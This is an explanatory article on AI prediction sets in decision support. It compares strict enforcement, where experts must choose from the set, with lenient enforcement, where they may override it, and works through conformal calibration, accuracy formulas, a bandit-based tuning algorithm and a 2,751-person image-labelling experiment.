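# Strict and Lenient Enforcement of AI Prediction Sets on Expert Choices

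## What a prediction set is and what it means to enforce one

Some AI decision aids select a short list of candidate answers for each case, called a prediction set, and leave the final choice to a person. Most research on such aids concerns classification, where each case has one right answer among fixed options, such as the object in a photograph or the emotion in a comment. The aid's designer must also decide whether the person may choose an answer outside the set. Under strict enforcement, the person can choose only from the set, while under lenient enforcement, they see the set but can give any answer.

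Suppose someone has to label a photograph so distorted by noise that its subject is barely visible. There are 16 possible labels, including elephant, bear, dog and cat. An AI system shows her a prediction set of three: bear, dog and cat. She thinks she sees a trunk. A lenient system lets her answer "elephant" anyway. A strict system makes her choose one of the three labels shown, so if the animal is an elephant, her answer will be wrong.

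Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, gave 2,751 people almost exactly this task. Their paper calls the participants experts, as most papers in this field do, but they were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and needed no special training to recognise a bear.

### From a classifier's scores to a set

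The AI system in such a study is usually a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. For each photograph, it gives every label a number between 0 and 1, called a softmax score, and the 16 scores add up to 1. For the photograph above, the scores might be 0.46 for bear, 0.27 for dog, 0.14 for cat and 0.06 for elephant, with the remaining 0.07 spread over the other twelve labels and none of those above 0.02. The scores are not guaranteed to be accurate probabilities, so 0.46 does not necessarily mean a 46% chance that the animal is a bear.

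A designer could show the three highest-scoring labels every time. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) did this for one of their comparison groups in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, and the three labels included the right one in 94% to 98% of cases, depending on the task. But a fixed list is as long for an obvious photograph as for a very difficult one, and the designer learns how reliable it is only after choosing its length.

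In conformal prediction, the method behind most of the sets in this literature, the designer instead picks the reliability first, and the length of the list then varies from case to case. At about the same reliability, the conformal sets that Cresswell and colleagues built averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 labels.

Coverage measures reliability as the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the true answer. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples, called the calibration set, to choose a threshold so that the sets reach a chosen coverage. These examples must not have been used to train the classifier. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses about 500, but ten invented ones are enough to show the arithmetic.

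The designer runs the classifier on the ten calibration photographs and records the number it gives to the true label of each. Suppose these numbers are 0.97, 0.94, 0.90, 0.85, 0.78, 0.65, 0.52, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.03. The conformal score of a photograph is 1 minus that number, so the ten scores are 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.48, 0.70, 0.88 and 0.97. A high score means the classifier was badly wrong about the photograph, as with the last one, where it gave the true label only 3%.

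Next the designer chooses alpha, the allowed error rate. Target coverage is 1 − alpha, so with an alpha of 0.2, the sets should contain the true answer 80% of the time. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − alpha), rounded up, in the sorted list, where n is the number of calibration examples. Here n is 10, so the position is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, and the ninth smallest score is 0.88.

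The true label of a new photograph is unknown, so each possible label gets a score as if it were the true one: 0.54 for bear, 0.73 for dog, 0.86 for cat, 0.94 for elephant, and 0.98 or more for the rest. The prediction set includes every label whose score is at or below the threshold. Here it includes bear, dog and cat, and narrowly excludes elephant.

If the new photograph comes from the same source as the calibration photographs, the score of its true label is equally likely to land in any of eleven places relative to the ten known scores: below the smallest, in one of the nine gaps, or above the largest. In nine of those places it does not exceed the ninth smallest score, so the set contains the true label with probability 9/11, or about 82%. This coverage would hold even with a useless classifier, but the sets would be long and random, as Angelopoulos and Bates point out.

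### What alpha controls, and what it does not

A larger alpha gives smaller sets because it moves the threshold to an earlier position in the sorted list, where the score is lower, so fewer labels pass. The sets are also nested, so any label included at one alpha is also included at every smaller alpha. Here are the results for the same ten calibration scores and the same photograph.

| Alpha | Target coverage | Position in the list | Threshold | Labels in the set |
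|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 10th | 0.97 | bear, dog, cat, elephant |
| 0.2 | 80% | 9th | 0.88 | bear, dog, cat |
| 0.3 | 70% | 8th | 0.70 | bear |
| 0.4 | 60% | 7th | 0.48 | none |

At a threshold of 0.3, the set contains one label, so strict enforcement leaves no choice. At 0.4, the set is empty because even the best label scores worse than the threshold. An empty set cannot contain the true answer, so Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez let people choose among all 16 labels when the set was empty, under both strict and lenient enforcement.

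Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over cases, but this is easy to mistake for a guarantee about a single case. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) introduced some of its sets with the words "The classifier is 90% sure that the true answer is in", followed by the labels. Conformal prediction does not support that claim about a single image, because coverage can be well below 90% on hard images and above 90% on easy ones and still average 90%.

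The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. Cresswell and colleagues object that Babbar and colleagues hand-picked the images they showed, which breaks that condition, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The 82% in the example is an average over many possible calibration sets, and the threshold from any particular set of ten photographs will do better or worse. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a known formula for this spread. At an alpha of 0.2, the standard deviation is about 11 percentage points for ten calibration photographs and under 4 for 120, the number in the experiment with 2,751 people. The spread matters there because the method uses data to search for the alpha that makes people most accurate, and the average guarantee no longer applies once the choice of alpha depends on the calibration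 set.

Using 1 minus the true label's number as the conformal score gives the shortest sets on average, but on hard groups of cases the sets tend to contain the true label less often than the target rate. Some studies use a different score. A variant called adaptive prediction sets ranks the labels from most to least likely, adds up their numbers until it reaches the true label, and uses the total as the conformal score. Babbar and colleagues and Cresswell and colleagues both used RAPS, a version of this with a penalty that limits how many unlikely labels enter the set.

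### The two rules on the screen

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez introduced the terms "strict" and "lenient". They define a strict system as one in which the probability of any answer outside the prediction set is zero. A lenient system removes that constraint, so the expert can override the set by choosing an answer outside it. Experimenters have implemented each rule in two ways.

The simplest strict interface leaves the excluded options off the screen. One group in the study by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez answered multiple-choice questions that listed only the labels in the set. The other strict interface shows the excluded options but disables them. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) asked people to oversee a simulated delivery drone and choose among six actions in an emergency. Depending on the group, the screen greyed out none, two, four or five of the six. In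 *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) used a similar interface in a wildfire game, where players could not select the burning tiles that the system had faded. People can see what the system has ruled out when options are greyed out, but when options are missing, they have to remember the full menu to notice.

Neither of the greyed-out interfaces used conformal prediction. Faas and colleagues simulated the AI and always left the right action available, along with the alternatives that people in an earlier study had chosen most often. The wildfire system kept every action that an AI agent rated within an adjustable margin of its top choice, and it had no coverage target.

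The lenient interface closest to strict enforcement adds only an "Other" option. In the study by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, a second group saw the same multiple-choice questions with this option, which let them pick a label from outside the set, although the instructions encouraged them to stay within it.

The more open design lets people choose any label and shows the set as advice. Participants in the study by Cresswell and colleagues saw all 10 or 20 labels, together with the set and its coverage, and could choose any of them. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) used 1,000 labels and showed the set next to the image. People who disagreed with the set could type a label or search a tree of categories.

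All of these count as lenient, but the effort needed to override the set varies widely. With 20 labels on the screen, an override is a click like any other. Going through "Other" takes extra steps, and with 1,000 labels an override can require a search. Any comparison of how often people leave the set has to account for these differences.

A lenient interface also leaves people to decide how to use the set. They might choose only from the set unless something looks badly wrong, or form their own view first and use the set as a check. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) presents several such strategies and concludes that the best use of a conformal set is underdefined.

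### Where the rules came from

Both rules date from 2022. Straitouri and colleagues posted the first version of *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* in January. Babbar and colleagues followed in May and describe the two projects as concurrent.

Babbar and colleagues wanted AI advice to show how uncertain the classifier is, which a single suggested label doesn't do. A set of five labels, for example, makes the uncertainty plain. In their tests with people, they fixed alpha at 0.1, showed the sets as advice and let participants choose any label. Participants rated the sets as more useful than single suggestions.

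Straitouri and colleagues were concerned instead with people who receive one suggested label and have to judge when to follow it. Because a classifier's accuracy varies from case to case, people who judge badly can end up less accurate than they would have been alone, and no one had found a dependable way to prevent this. The researchers removed the need for that judgement by requiring people to answer from the prediction set. The designer can then use alpha to control both how often the system misleads people and how many options they have to tell apart. If people may leave the set, good results again depend on their knowing when to leave it.

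They formally required a person to be right at least as often with the system as without it. A system that always displays every label meets that requirement without helping anyone, so they looked for the one with the highest accuracy among the systems that meet it. The search is short because n calibration examples allow only n different thresholds.

The argument is good as far as it goes, but it shifts judgement from the user to the designer, who has to choose alpha and find calibration cases that resemble the ones people will meet. The first evidence was also thin. Straitouri and colleagues tested the idea in simulations, using a statistical model of choice instead of real people, and Cresswell and colleagues criticised them for it. In the later experiment with 2,751 participants, the strict group was more accurate than the lenient group.

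Straitouri and her co-authors defend restricting an expert's choices by comparing it to aviation, where pilots fly every day with automated systems that prevent them from taking certain actions in normal operation. Both 2023 papers make this comparison in a footnote, and *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* adds that in extreme circumstances the expert should perhaps still be able to switch the system off.

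The comparison is loose because cockpit systems act on their monitoring of the aircraft's surroundings, whereas a prediction set excludes options that a classifier scores low. It also excludes the right answer at a rate the designer has accepted in advance. Participants in the experiment could not turn off the strict interface either. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) later proposed a way for designers to cap how often the restriction causes people to mislabel cases they would have labelled correctly alone.

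## Where each rule gains and loses accuracy

A strict and a lenient system that show the same prediction sets can give different results when an expert would rather answer from outside the set. She may be right, as when the answer is elephant and the set contains only bear, dog and cat, or she may be rejecting a correct answer that is in the set. The better rule is the one that produces more correct answers across both kinds of case.

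The formulas below leave out empty sets, which give people the full menu under both rules.

### Strict accuracy is coverage times p

Let c be coverage, and let p be the chance that a person picks the true answer when the set contains it. Under strict enforcement she is right only if the set contains the true answer and she then picks it, so

strict accuracy = c × p

Since p cannot exceed 1, strict accuracy cannot exceed c. At 95% coverage, the true answer is missing from 5% of the lists, so those cases are forced errors whatever the expert's skill. In 2024, Straitouri and colleagues proposed a cap on lost right answers. It relies on using the answers people give without the system to estimate how many right answers will be lost to forced errors. The estimate assumes that a person never does worse with a shorter list that still contains the true answer.

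How close people get to the ceiling depends on p, the probability that they pick the true label when it is on the list. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extremes. An expert verifier always picks the true label if it is listed, so p is 1. A random guesser given a list of bear, dog and cat has a p of one third. Real people fall between the two, and their p is usually lower when the list is longer.

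In their 2022 simulations, Straitouri and colleagues estimated p from the mistakes people make without help. Suppose that people who see a noisy photograph of a bear, with all 16 labels available, answer "bear" 60% of the time, "dog" 20%, "cat" 10% and something else 10%. If they can choose only among bear, dog and cat, the model drops the other answers and keeps the rest in proportion, so p is 0.60 / 0.90, or 67%. With only bear and dog, p is 75%, and with bear alone it is 100%. Strict enforcement gains accuracy by removing wrong answers that people would otherwise have given.

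The model assumes that removing one option does not change how people weigh the others against each other. Experiments in psychology and marketing have often found that it does. Straitouri and colleagues therefore simulated people whose choices strongly violated the assumption, and those people still did better with the system than without it.

A larger alpha shortens the sets, which raises p and lowers c. In the simulations, accuracy rose with alpha up to a best value, then fell. The best alpha was smaller for more accurate people, because they make few mistakes that a short list could prevent, and when the list omits the correct answer, they would usually have got the case right without it.

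Leaving out the most likely label can sometimes raise accuracy. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three labels, here called bear, dog and cat, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. A person never confuses dogs with cats, but she answers "bear" for 40% of the dogs and 40% of the cats, and when the animal is a bear she picks one of the three labels at random. With all three labels on the list, she is right 49% of the time. If the designer removes "bear", she is right about every dog and every cat, so her accuracy rises to 60%. Coverage falls from 100% to 60%, but p rises from 0.49 to 1.

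Conformal prediction cannot produce that set, because it adds labels in order of score, and "bear" has the best score. De Toni and colleagues also prove that finding the best set for a case is computationally intractable in general, so they propose an approximate method that builds sets label by label, using a model of the person's mistakes. By that model's estimate, the resulting set is never worse than a conformal set.

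### What overrides gain and what they cost

Three more quantities describe a lenient system. Let o_out be the share of people who override when the set lacks the true answer, and s the share of those overrides that are right. Let o_in be the share who override when the set contains the true answer; these overrides are always wrong.

When the set contains the true answer, a share 1 − o_in of people stay inside it, and they are right at the rate p. When the set lacks the true answer, only people who override can be right. Putting the two together,

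lenient accuracy = c × (1 − o_in) × p + (1 − c) × o_out × s

Subtracting the strict accuracy, c × p, leaves (1 − c) × o_out × s − c × o_in × p. So lenient enforcement wins when

(1 − c) × o_out × s > c × o_in × p

The left side is the share of cases that people get right because of helpful overrides, and the right side is the share of right answers they lose through harmful overrides.

This invented example has 1,000 cases and 95% coverage (c = 0.95). People pick the true answer 92% of the time when the set contains it (p = 0.92). They override 4% of the sets that contain the true answer (o_in = 0.04) and half of those that lack it (o_out = 0.5), and 60% of the overrides in the second group are right (s = 0.6).

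The set contains the true answer in 950 cases, and people using the strict system get 92% of these right, or 874. Under the lenient system, people override 38 of these 950 sets, and they would have been right in about 35 of those cases if they had chosen from the set. They also override 25 of the 50 sets that lack the true answer, and are right 15 times. The lenient system therefore gets 874 − 35 + 15, or about 854, right.

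People in this example are fairly good at noticing a bad set. They leave bad sets more than twelve times as often as good ones, and they are usually right when they leave a bad set. The lenient system is still less accurate because there are 19 good sets for every bad one. The two rules would be equally accurate if o_in were about 1.7%, or roughly 16 harmful overrides in 950 cases.

At 80% coverage, 200 sets lack the true answer. If experts behave as before, helpful overrides now add 60 correct answers and harmful ones remove about 29, so the lenient system gets about 31 more cases right than the strict one. The table extends the calculation to two other levels of coverage.

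| Coverage | Strict: right answers | Lost to harmful overrides | Rescued by helpful overrides | Lenient: right answers | o_in at which the rules tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 911 | 36 | 3 | 877 | 0.3% |
| 95% | 874 | 35 | 15 | 854 | 1.7% |
| 90% | 828 | 33 | 30 | 825 | 3.6% |
| 80% | 736 | 29 | 60 | 767 | 8.2% |

With these numbers, the two rules are equally accurate at a coverage of about 89%. The lenient system does better at 80% coverage, but its 767 right answers are far fewer than the 874 that strict enforcement gets at 95%. Even if the shorter sets at 80% coverage raised p to 1, the strict system could get at most 800 right. A designer who is free to choose alpha should compare the best strict system with the best lenient one.

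The table also omits the drawback of higher coverage, because p is fixed at 0.92 in every row. With a real classifier, higher coverage means longer sets and a lower p, so the best alpha is not zero.

### How far to trust the break-even condition

The formula for lenient accuracy assumes that people who override a good set would otherwise have been right at the same rate as everyone else, p. This may overstate the advantage of strict enforcement. People probably override good sets more often when the photograph is hard or they have misread it, and some of them would have picked a wrong label from the list anyway. If only half of the 38 harmful overrides in the example replaced a right answer, the lenient system would lose 19 right answers instead of 35. It would then get 870 right, still slightly fewer than the strict system. The two would tie if the people who overrode good sets would otherwise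 have been right only 39% of the time.

A second assumption is that the option to leave the set does not affect people who stay in it. Someone who knows she can leave may study the listed labels more or less carefully, and then p would differ between the rules.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something has gone wrong. Here the signal is a set without the true answer, o_out is the hit rate and o_in is the false alarm rate. To break even, the hit rate must be c / (1 − c) × p / s times the false alarm rate. In the example, this factor is about 29 at 95% coverage and about 6 at 80%, while people's actual hit rate is 12.5 times their false alarm rate. Encouraging them to override more freely would probably raise both rates, so it may not help.

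The condition also matters for explaining why the strict group was more accurate in the experiment with 2,751 people. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez point out that, in the lenient group, the wrong answers people gave when the set contained the true label consistently outnumbered the right answers they gave when it didn't. De Toni and colleagues repeat the comparison and take this as the reason the lenient group did worse.

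Comparing rescues with all the wrong answers lenient users give when the set contains the true label cannot show which rule is more accurate, because some of those answers are wrong picks from inside the set, a mistake strict users also make. In the 80% row of the table, lenient users give about 93 such wrong answers against 60 rescues, which suggests that the lenient system should lose, but it wins by 31. About 61 of the 93 errors are wrong picks from the set, and only 32 are overrides. The correct comparison is between the rescues and the right answers that harmful overrides displaced.

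### What a more accurate classifier changes

A better classifier doesn't change coverage, which alpha sets, but it produces smaller sets, including more with only one option. When that option is the true answer, a strict user has to choose it, so p rises.

Straitouri and colleagues simulated the strict system on tasks with ten labels, choosing alpha for each pairing of person and classifier. A simulated person who was right half of the time alone reached 55% accuracy with a classifier that was 30% accurate, 68% with one at 50%, 80% with one at 70% and 93% with one at 90%. Each pair did better than the person or the classifier alone. The researchers also used a set of small photographs in ten categories, with about 50 human answers per photograph. People labelled these correctly 94.7% of the time, and the three classifiers were between 92.8% and 96.4% accurate. The strict system raised the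 estimated accuracy to about 99%.

That last figure comes from the choice model, but it remains fairly accurate when that model is wrong. With classifiers this accurate, many of the sets contain only the true label, so how people choose from a list doesn't matter in those cases.

The designer can also use some of the improvement to raise coverage, choosing a smaller alpha without getting long sets. Lenient users then have fewer chances to find a right answer that the set omits. At 99% coverage, only ten sets in 1,000 lack the true answer, and the people in the example find it in three of those cases. Harmful overrides also reduce accuracy more, because someone who leaves a correct single-option set always gives up a right answer.

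Both effects favour strict enforcement if people keep overriding at the same rate, but they may not. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of how people comply with automation, summarises earlier research on automated diagnosis as showing that people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, though less than the higher reliability warrants. So o_in would probably fall as coverage rises. For the lenient system to stay level in the example, o_in would have to fall by a factor of five between 95% and 99% coverage. If people also left bad sets less often, there would be even fewer rescues.

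### What strict enforcement lets a designer infer

Finding the best alpha requires knowing how accurate people are at each possible value. Testing every value on many people is slow, because a calibration set of 120 photographs allows 120 different thresholds.

Under strict enforcement, a person is certain to fail if the true answer is not in the set. Once the designer knows the true answer to a case, she can record a failure for every value of alpha whose set would have excluded it, without asking anyone to answer. Values that produce the same set for a photograph also share a result, since the person would have seen the same list. One observed answer therefore gives information about many values of alpha.

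To learn more from each answer, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume counterfactual monotonicity. Under this assumption, if a person would pick the true answer for a photograph from one prediction set, she would also pick it from any smaller set within it that still contains the true answer.

The assumption is plausible, since a shorter list removes only wrong answers, but it can fail. For example, someone choosing between "bear" and "dog" may wrongly pick "bear", when seeing "cat" on the list might have prompted her to check the ears and choose "dog". No experiment can check the assumption directly, because nobody can judge the same photograph afresh with two different lists. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested a weaker version, that people are more often right on average with a smaller set that contains the true answer. This held in their data except on easy photographs, where almost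 everyone was right regardless of the list's length.

### One round of the tuning algorithm

The counterfactual successive elimination algorithm uses these inferences. It adapts a standard method for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines with unknown payouts while losing as little as possible. Here each value of alpha is a machine, and a right answer is a win.

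Suppose seven values of alpha are still under consideration. The photograph shows a dog, and the classifier ranks the labels in the order bear, dog, cat, elephant, bird, truck.

| Alpha | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | bear, dog, cat, elephant, bird, truck |
| 0.10 | bear, dog, cat, elephant, bird |
| 0.15 | bear, dog, cat, elephant |
| 0.20 | bear, dog, cat |
| 0.25 | bear, dog |
| 0.30 | bear, dog |
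| 0.35 | bear |

The algorithm starts with the median value, 0.20, so the person sees bear, dog and cat.

If she answers "dog", she is right. At 0.25 and 0.30 the set is smaller but still contains "dog", so by counterfactual monotonicity she would have been right there too. At 0.35 the set lacks "dog", so she would certainly have failed. From this one answer we know the outcome at four of the seven values, but not at 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15.

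If she answers "bear", she is wrong although the true label was on her list. Counterfactual monotonicity implies that she would also have failed with the longer lists at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. She would certainly have failed at 0.35. The outcomes at 0.25 and 0.30 are unknown, because a shorter list might have led her to the right answer.

If the photograph had shown an elephant, the set at an alpha of 0.20 would not have included the true label. She would have failed at that alpha and every larger one, and the designer could know this without assuming anything about people.

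The algorithm then moves to a new photograph, and often a new person, and shows the set for the median of the values that still lack a result. Each answer gives a result for at least about half of them, so three answers are enough for seven values and seven are enough for 120. When every value has a result, the algorithm computes each value's success rate with a margin of error. It discards any value whose upper limit is below another value's lower limit, and starts again with the rest.

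The margin is √(2 log T / n), where T is the total number of answers the designer plans to collect and n is the number of results for that value of alpha. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez had 1,080 photographs left after calibration. If each answer informed only one of 120 values, every value would get nine results and a margin of ±1.25. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, so the ordinary method could not discard any value. When seven answers give a result for all 120 values, each value gets about 154 results and the margin shrinks to ±0.30, which still removes only values that trail the best by more than 60 percentage points.

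### The regret bounds and the evidence

Regret is the average number of right answers the designer loses by experimenting instead of using the best alpha from the start. For ordinary successive elimination with m values of alpha, Slivkins proves in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) that regret after t answers is at most on the order of √(m × t × log T). Under counterfactual monotonicity, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez prove that regret is at most on the order of √(t × log m × log T).

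The limit now depends on the logarithm of the number of values, which is why the improvement is called exponential. With 120 values, the limit is about one-fifth as large, if the constants omitted from both expressions are similar.

They then replayed the answers from their strict group through six algorithms, 30 times each. The versions that used only forced failures and identical sets had lower regret than the ordinary ones, and the versions that also used counterfactual monotonicity had the lowest. The best was a variant of UCB1, another standard method, which always tries the value with the highest upper confidence bound. This variant has no proven limit on its regret.

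To see what happens when the assumption fails, the researchers took photographs from the study and shuffled people's successes and failures among the sets that contained the true label. Even when they shuffled the results for every photograph, the alpha that the UCB1 variant found gave an accuracy only 3.8% below the best. This is a mild test, because shuffling removes the link between set size and success but does not create a task in which larger sets help people.

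The method eventually needs the true answer to every case, which may not be available outside a study. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) covers conformal sets when the true label becomes known only if it is in the set. A strict designer would then learn that a set had missed the true label, and so that every shorter set would have missed it too, but not how much longer the set needed to be.

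The reasoning is also hard to apply to sequential decisions. In the wildfire game, choosing which tile to treat changes the forest for every later move, so the result of one game does not show what would have happened under a tighter restriction. Straitouri and colleagues instead rely on similar degrees of restriction producing similar average scores, which they guarantee by adding a little random noise to the AI agent's ratings. Their algorithm tries the midpoint of each range of restriction, drops the ranges whose midpoints score clearly worse than the best, and splits the rest in half.

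### Which inference fails when people may override

Under lenient enforcement, failure is no longer certain when the set omits the correct answer. In the dog example, the designer could record a failure at 0.35 because the only label there was "bear". If the screen also offers "Other", the same person might click it and answer "dog". This is plausible because she has just recognised the dog in a list of three.

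The designer also learns less from wrong answers under lenient enforcement. Suppose the animal is an elephant, and the expert sees bear, dog and cat and answers "bear". Under strict enforcement, she would have failed at every larger alpha too. Under lenient enforcement, she might have overridden the set if "bear" had been the only suggestion, and the designer can't tell from her original answer whether she would have.

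Under lenient enforcement, two values of alpha that give the same set still share a result. A designer could also keep assuming counterfactual monotonicity for sets that contain the true answer, but the assumption would have to cover more. For example, it would have to rule out that a person who finds the dog in a list of three distrusts a list of two and chooses an answer outside it. The designer certainly loses the inference that a person must fail when the set omits the true answer, which was the only inference about different sets that needed no theory of how people choose.

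She could try to replace it with a model of when people override the set. Straitouri and colleagues considered doing this in 2022 to compare their system with the lenient one of Babbar and colleagues. They found that the theory of choice offers little guidance on how people choose when they see a set but may give any answer.

The alternative is to measure, as Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) do in *Should I stay or should I show?*, which studies when a system should show people information they are free to ignore, such as a classifier's prediction. Nobody can observe the same person deciding the same case both with and without the information, so the comparison needs at least two people per case, one who sees the information and one who doesn't. The difference between the two groups' average error rates gives the effect for the population, not for any one person, and only if the people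 in the two groups are interchangeable.

For a lenient system with 120 possible thresholds, the same approach requires the designer to collect separate answers for every threshold that gives a different set, so the regret limit is again close to the ordinary one.

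## The direct experiment: image labelling with and without an "Other" option

Which rule is more accurate depends on how often people override good sets and bad ones, and that has to be measured with people. The most direct test is the study by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (final version 2024). They gave people the same prediction sets under both rules and compared how often each group labelled the images correctly. In total, 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers.

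### The photographs and the lists

The photographs come from ImageNet16H, which Mark Steyvers and colleagues released in 2022. It contains 1,200 images from 207 narrow categories, merged into 16 broad ones: five animals, five vehicles and six household objects. Merging them removes most disputes about the right answer, since people who disagree about a dog's breed will still agree that it is a dog.

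Each image comes in four versions with increasing phase noise, a distortion that scrambles its outlines. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used only one of the four noise levels (110, from 80, 95, 110 and 125), because people recognise the object at that level only some of the time. Participants who could choose from all 16 labels were right 76.0% of the time.

The classifier was VGG-19, an image-recognition network designed in 2014, which Steyvers's group had adapted to noisy images. It was right 84.8% of the time, nearly nine percentage points more than the people it was helping. The researchers picked 120 images at random for calibration and kept the other 1,080 for the comparison.

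Each image has only 16 possible non-empty lists: the classifier's top label alone, its top two labels, and so on up to all 16. The study covered all of these lists, giving 19,200 combinations of image and list, with about ten answers per combination across the two rules.

These answers are enough to work out accuracy at any alpha, because they cover all 120 possible thresholds. For an alpha of 0.05, the threshold is the 115th smallest of the 120 calibration scores. The researchers look up which list each of the 1,080 images would get at that threshold, then average the accuracy of the answers people gave when shown those lists.

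This saves much data collection, but it may have changed how the lenient group behaved. At any fixed alpha, a conformal predictor tends to give hard images longer lists, so users can take a long list as a sign that the classifier is unsure. When a study covers every list for every image, some participants get a one-label list for a barely visible bear, and others get a twelve-label list for an obvious clock. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez do not describe how they sorted the lists into questionnaires. If they mixed them freely, participants could infer little about difficulty from a list's length, and had less information for deciding whether to override it than users of a real system would.

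### The two questionnaires

The researchers created 715 questionnaires. Each question paired a noisy image with a multiple-choice list, and the lenient version added an "Other" option. The consent forms for the two versions were similar except for the description of the procedure and the example question.

When the list has one label, participants under strict enforcement must choose it, so their accuracy equals the classifier's accuracy on the same images. Under lenient enforcement, they can still click "Other".

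Participants answered about 71 questions on average. The researchers paid £9 an hour and spent £7,150 on the whole study, or £2.60 a person. That covers about 17 minutes, so people probably spent less than 15 seconds on each image. Overriding the set took an extra step, and the researchers mention no bonus for right answers that might have encouraged people to take it.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez report the numbers of participants and answers only for the study as a whole, and do not say how many people worked under each rule or whether they assigned people to the rules at random. This matters because individual ability varied a lot. When the researchers split participants into a more accurate and a less accurate half, the two halves were far apart on moderately hard images. The accuracy axis runs from about 50% to 80% for the less accurate half and from 75% to 90% for the more accurate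 half. Splitting people by their scores exaggerates such differences, but a modest imbalance in ability between the strict and lenient groups could still produce a difference of a few points. Random assignment of more than a thousand people to each rule would make that unlikely. The omission matters more if the researchers ran the two versions at different times or recruited for them separately.

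The answers themselves are public, in a dataset called ImageNet16H-PS that Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez released with their code.

### Accuracy under each rule

The strict group was more accurate than the lenient group at every competitive value of alpha. The researchers plot both curves with 95% confidence bands, but they don't give numbers for the best strict accuracy or the gap, and they report no statistical test of the difference.

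The best strict accuracy must be below 90%. The chart's accuracy axis has marks every 2.5 points from 75% to 87.5%, and if the curve had reached 90%, that mark would be visible too.

In a later reanalysis, Giacchetta and colleagues found that the lenient answers at an alpha of 0.05 were about 85% accurate on the 240 images they had set aside for testing. If those images are typical, the strict group's lead at that alpha was less than five percentage points.

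| Who chose the label | Accuracy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People with all 16 labels | 76.0% | Printed by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez |
| The classifier alone | 84.8% | Printed, for 1,080 images |
| Lenient group, alpha of 0.05 | about 85% | Reanalysis by Giacchetta and colleagues, 240 images |
| Strict group, best alpha | above the lenient curve, below 90% | Read off a chart |

The lenient group with prediction sets was therefore much more accurate than people alone, but only about as accurate as the classifier alone. The strict group probably did better than the classifier, but by at most five points. A designer who cared only about accuracy on this task could get most of the benefit by using the classifier alone.

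The two curves meet at high alpha, where so many sets are empty that both groups are only as accurate as people without help. The overlap starts earlier than one might expect, because the classifier's top label is the first to enter any set and is right for 84.8% of images. Once coverage drops below that, some images whose top label is right must have an empty set. This applies to at least about 15% of images at an alpha of 0.3 and 35% at 0.5.

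So at larger values of alpha, the strict system lets the person choose freely on a good share of the images, those where the classifier is least sure. The rules differ only on the remaining images, and the difference matters most at small alpha, where nearly every image has a list.

The strict group's leads at different alphas are not separate confirmations, because the same answers can count towards more than one point on the curve. An image that gets its top two labels at an alpha of 0.08, for example, may well get the same two at 0.09. If the strict group happened to contain better labellers, it would lead along the whole curve.

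The strict curve also made it possible to compare two ways of choosing alpha. The real answers were less accurate at the alpha chosen with Straitouri, Wang and colleagues' choice model than at the alpha found by the counterfactual UCB1 algorithm.

### Why the lenient group did worse

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez blame the gap on the lenient group's failures when the set contained the true label. These failures outnumbered the group's helpful overrides. According to the chart's legend and the description in their code repository, the failures include only answers from outside a set that contained the true label, so they are harmful overrides. This makes the comparison better than their summary suggests, because the summary's wording also covers wrong picks from inside the set, which strict participants make too.

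The counts still do not show how many of the harmful overrides displaced a right answer, which decides whether the strict rule does better. The researchers collected some evidence on this by measuring how often participants under the strict rule picked the true label when it was on their list. They sorted the images into five groups by how often people got them right. On the hardest fifth, the chart's axis runs from 30% to 60%, and accuracy was higher on shorter lists. The axis runs from 70% to 90% on the next fifth and from 90% to 96% on the middle fifth. The chart leaves out the two easiest groups.

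Most harmful overrides seem likely to have happened on the hardest fifth of images. In that case, perhaps half or fewer of them replaced a right answer, and strict enforcement would do better only if harmful overrides outnumbered helpful ones by at least two to one. If most harmful overrides happened on clearer images, a smaller margin would be enough. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez do not report the margin in numbers.

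Someone could check this with the public dataset. For each harmful override, the strict group's success rate on the same image and the same list estimates how often staying inside the list would have given the right answer. Each estimate would be rough, with only a handful of answers per combination, but the average over a few hundred overrides would be much more precise. That average might still be too high, because people who leave a good set may be worse than average at reading that image.

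The counts are also hard to turn into rates without the size of the lenient group. The chart's axis goes up to about 300 answers at each alpha. If each image had one lenient answer at a given alpha, 200 harmful overrides would be 19% of the answers, and the lenient group would be overriding good sets often. If each image had five, the same count would be under 4%, and the group would be following good sets nearly all the time.

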